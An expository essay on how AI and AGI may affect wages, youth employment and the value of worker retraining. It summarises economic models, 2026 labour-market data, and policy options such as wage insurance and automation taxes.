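Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs only recombine old abilities. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what a chatbot should produce, writes a request and judges the answer, using abilities people had long before chatbots existed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can, could therefore do a new job as soon as it was invented.

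Wages in their model depend on whether people or machines are scarcer. Suppose the economy's machines can do four times as much work as all its workers. If AI can handle exactly 80 per cent of tasks, the two are in balance, because four units of machine work spread over 80 per cent of tasks is the same per task as one unit of human work spread over the other 20 per cent. Below 80 per cent, human work is scarcer and pays well. Above it, the remaining tasks don't need everybody, some people have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what the machines cost. In general, wages collapse when the share of tasks that AI can do exceeds

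K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of work machines can do and L the amount people can do. If firms built enough machines to do nine times the work of the workforce, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent. Wages therefore depend on a race between what AI can do and how fast firms build the machines to run it.

In the model, retraining can help workers only below the threshold, by moving them towards tasks that still need people. Above it, every job pays the same low wage, so workers gain nothing by changing jobs.

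Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The timing of the collapse in the third row comes from a later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of tasks in each period, never all of them | They keep rising, at about the pace of the past century |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | They rise at first, then collapse before AI can do everything |
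| AGI in five years | All tasks within five years | They start to collapse in the third year |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, such as office work, but not a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then recover once firms have built enough machines |

These are simulations of chosen assumptions, not forecasts. The five-year and 20-year versions match the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

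Pascual Restrepo helped develop the theory of new tasks, but his paper on AGI, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), doesn't rely on it. The paper divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is a likely bottleneck, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. Given enough computing power, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work is left to people alone.

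The cost of the computing power needed to copy the work then limits pay in both kinds of work. If copying an hour of a paralegal's work takes $12 of computing power, no employer will pay a person more than $12 for that hour. People in work that hasn't been automated earn less than their limit, because otherwise employers would automate it. Workers in Restrepo's model can't retrain, but the same logic applies to those who can. A course would raise their pay only by moving them into work that takes more computing power to copy.

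Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI, since people could in principle go on working with one another as before. This can be reconciled with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the starting points differ. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, while Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines that already make human labour scarce and valuable, and they lose this extra value. Restrepo's proof also assumes that land, energy and other resources don't run short, and it covers only total wages, so individual workers could still earn less.

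The disagreement with the optimists is about whether people will always be better than AI at some tasks that others will pay for. The history of new work can't settle this, because earlier machines that took over old tasks could not learn new ones by themselves. But theories of AGI don't show when AI will be able to do that, or how long firms will take to use it.

Retraining could also fail in a milder way, if there were enough jobs but not enough good ones. Jacobs points out in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that people who retrain usually want a more secure or better-paid job. Earlier technologies did not raise overall unemployment, but there is evidence that they temporarily reduced the number of skilled occupations workers could move into.

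### What has happened so far

American employment figures do not yet show mass displacement. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment at the firms in these records grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

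Young workers have done much worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment has fallen by about 11 per cent since 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. The 13 per cent that news reports often give for last year comes from an older method, which adjusted for events at individual firms. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

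The fall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of working alongside it. This is the pattern one would expect if AI were the cause, and interest rates or remote work would not easily produce it. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

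Anthropic's study of AI and the labour market, published before the August figures, looked at unemployment instead. It scored occupations by how much of their work people were already handing to the company's Claude models, then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent who had no exposure. Unemployment had risen slightly more among exposed workers since late 2022, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled their unemployment rate from 3 to 6 per cent. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds starting work in exposed jobs each month was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant.

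Companies blamed AI for 208,000 job losses between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is roughly 59,000 a year, or about one for every eighteen Americans who lost a long-held job. The count could be too high, because some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because others may replace people without announcing it. Overall unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

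AI is also creating work. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction tied to data centres accounts for 319,000 jobs above the trend, more than all the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. Many of these jobs will end once the data centres are built. Work Shift reports that OpenAI expects a planned data centre in Ohio to create 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 long-term ones.

### People who never had the old job

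A 23-year-old who can't get hired has lost a career, but because she hasn't lost a job, programmes for displaced workers don't cover her. Sector programmes such as Year Up do take people her age. She has no past wage on which to base wage insurance, and often too little work history to draw unemployment benefits. She may also be missing from Anthropic's comparison, because the survey it used lists no previous occupation for many people entering the labour market.

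Rachel Lipson, quoted by Work Shift, argues that training alone can't make up for a fall in entry-level hiring. She wants policymakers to find out first whether young people lack skills, can't find the right employers, cost employers more than they produce at first, or face a real shortage of openings. A course addresses only the lack of skills. A hiring subsidy would be more useful for young people who cost employers too much at first.

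The same fall in hiring probably affects older workers who retrain. A 45-year-old claims clerk who qualifies in IT support has twenty years' experience in insurance but none in IT, so she applies for the entry-level jobs that employers are cutting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew for experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, and fell for young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge that can be taught from books. Courses mostly teach book knowledge, so an experienced worker who changes occupation may lose the protection that experience gives.

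### Training in slumps and booms

If AI displaces millions of workers, it matters a great deal whether retraining works better when jobs are scarce. Card, Kluve and Weber's review found larger effects in recessions. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues at first linked WIOA's high recent returns to a tight labour market, but they no longer treat that as the main reason.

Studying costs less in a slump because people give up less pay. Suppose a man could earn $38,000 in a new job, and a free one-year course would add $3,000 a year to his pay. In a boom he has a 90 per cent chance of a job during the year of the course, so he gives up $34,200 on average and needs more than eleven years to recover it. In a slump his chance is 40 per cent, so he gives up $15,200 and needs about five years. But if the slump lasts and only half of the graduates find jobs that use the course, the average gain drops to $1,500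 a year and he needs about ten years. The Ohio college students who finished in the recovery did better than those who finished in the recession, which fits this pattern.

Hyman's TAA study, by contrast, found larger gains where unemployment was high, but approval for TAA in those areas also led many workers to move or change industry. If AI cuts office work in every city at once, moving will help much less.

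Some of training's apparent advantage in recessions may also be an illusion. In the French experiment, jobseekers who received help took jobs that others would have got. If trainees do the same, a trial in a slump could show a large gain for them that came at the expense of other jobseekers. In a mass displacement, it is most reasonable to expect that trainees will lose less in earnings than usual while they study, but will gain much only if hiring has recovered by the time they finish.

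### Why firms might automate too much

Hiring could take longer to recover if the layoffs themselves reduce demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms will replace more workers than is in their own interest, because those workers are also customers.

Suppose ten firms each employ clerks on $50,000, and AI can do a clerk's job for $15,000. Replacing one clerk saves the firm $35,000. If the clerk recovers only 30 per cent of her old pay, through a new job or benefits, she has $35,000 less to spend. If she would have spent half of that on the ten firms' products, the firms together lose $17,500 in sales. The firm that dismissed her bears only a tenth of this loss, $1,750, so it would replace her even in cases where all ten would be better off keeping their clerks. An agreement to keep clerks would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking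 it.

The table applies their formulas to this example, assuming that the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from zero for the first job to $50,000 for the last.

| Share of lost pay that workers recover | Jobs that firms replace | Replacement that would maximise joint profits | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 points |
| 60% | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| 80% | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
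| 100% | 70% | 70% | None |

Retraining that helps people recover more of their pay narrows the excess by making layoffs less damaging. But firms replace slightly more people as recovery improves, because each layoff reduces their sales by less.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would eliminate excess automation entirely. In the example, the tax would be $15,750 per job replaced when workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, and $4,500 when they recover 80 per cent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. Wage insurance would have the same effect as training in the model, because only the income recovered matters there. It would also work sooner, because it has no lock-in effect.

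The size of the problem depends on how much income displaced workers lose. The 30 per cent is the paper's illustration, but American men laid off in recessions still earned about 60 per cent of their old pay in the first year and 80 per cent or more later. The model also makes other pessimistic assumptions. In its basic version, firms' owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. Firms also still sell the same amount at lower prices, so part of their loss is a saving for customers, which the calculation leaves out. The argument is a good reason to worry about rapid layoffs that leave people with little income, but a weaker reason to tax automation while unemployment is 4 per cent.

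### If a few occupations shrink

Most past findings would still apply if AI eliminated some occupations while the rest of the economy kept hiring. The current figures are closest to this case, apart from the weakness in young people's employment. Men displaced during an expansion lost about 10 per cent of their pay in the long run, or $5,000 a year for the man who earned $50,000. In Washington State, a year of college credits raised the pay of men aged 35 and over by 8 per cent. The same gain would recover about $3,600 of his annual loss.

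How quickly occupations decline would still matter, as the contrast between workers in Sweden's shrinking occupations and American telephone operators suggests. Wage insurance should work much as it did under TAA, because there would be jobs to take.

Results for particular courses, such as office work under TAA or IT support at Per Scholas, need the most caution, because AI may since have taken over much of the work those courses trained people for.

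### If much office work goes within a few years

Anthropic calculates that if employers laid off everyone in the tenth of the workforce most exposed to AI, unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 per cent, compared with a peak of about 10 per cent in the Great Recession. The best guide to workers' losses would then be recession layoffs, which cut pay by 15 to 20 per cent in the long run, though the losses would probably be larger. A year of college would make up only a third to a little under half of a 15 to 20 per cent loss, and only for people who found work afterwards.

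The WIOA results would no longer apply directly. If a million office workers trained each year and 16 per cent chose truck driving, the same share as among recent trainees, 160,000 more people would look for truck-driving jobs each year. That many applicants would lower pay even if there were enough trucks. Manning and Aguirre's index of who can adapt would also be less reliable, because many similar occupations would be shrinking at the same time.

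Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation offers some hope, because wages recover once firms have built enough machines to make human work scarce again. Displaced workers would need support until the slump ended and a course timed to finish near then, but nobody would know the date in advance. The most relevant evidence is from Ohio and TAA, on people who finished training in a bad year. It favours paying people an income for longer and letting them delay or extend their studies, instead of hurrying everyone through short courses in the first year.

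### If AI does nearly all paid work

The findings on what training adds to pay would not apply at all, because they measure how much more trained people earn than untrained people in an economy where employers need human skills. In this case, employers mostly don't need them. Even the Danish degrees worked because better jobs were available.

Society might choose to keep some jobs for humans even if AI could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough such jobs would keep wages growing even after AI could do everything. People would need training for these jobs, but retraining would help only if society reserved a large amount of work for humans. Otherwise, displaced workers would compete for a few places.

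Retraining could also pay well for a short time during the transition. Restrepo shows that if AI's abilities improve in jumps, people whose tasks it can't yet do may earn large temporary premiums. Their pay then drops at once when AI learns the last task that fits their skills. Suppose a shortage of people to install robots adds $30,000 a year to pay for eighteen months. Someone who gave up $19,000 to take a six-month course and then collected the whole $45,000 premium would come out $26,000 ahead. Someone who started a two-year course at the same time would finish just as the premium ended.

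Past evidence on the harm of losing a job would still apply, including the loss of income and the depression that retraining helped injured Danes avoid. Restrepo thinks work has also given people the sense that others would miss their contribution, which money would not replace. To replace the income, he suggests paying everyone from the returns on computing power, or treating computing power as a public resource. Kinder's objection that large universal payments would discourage people from doing essential jobs would then be much weaker, because AI would be doing those jobs.
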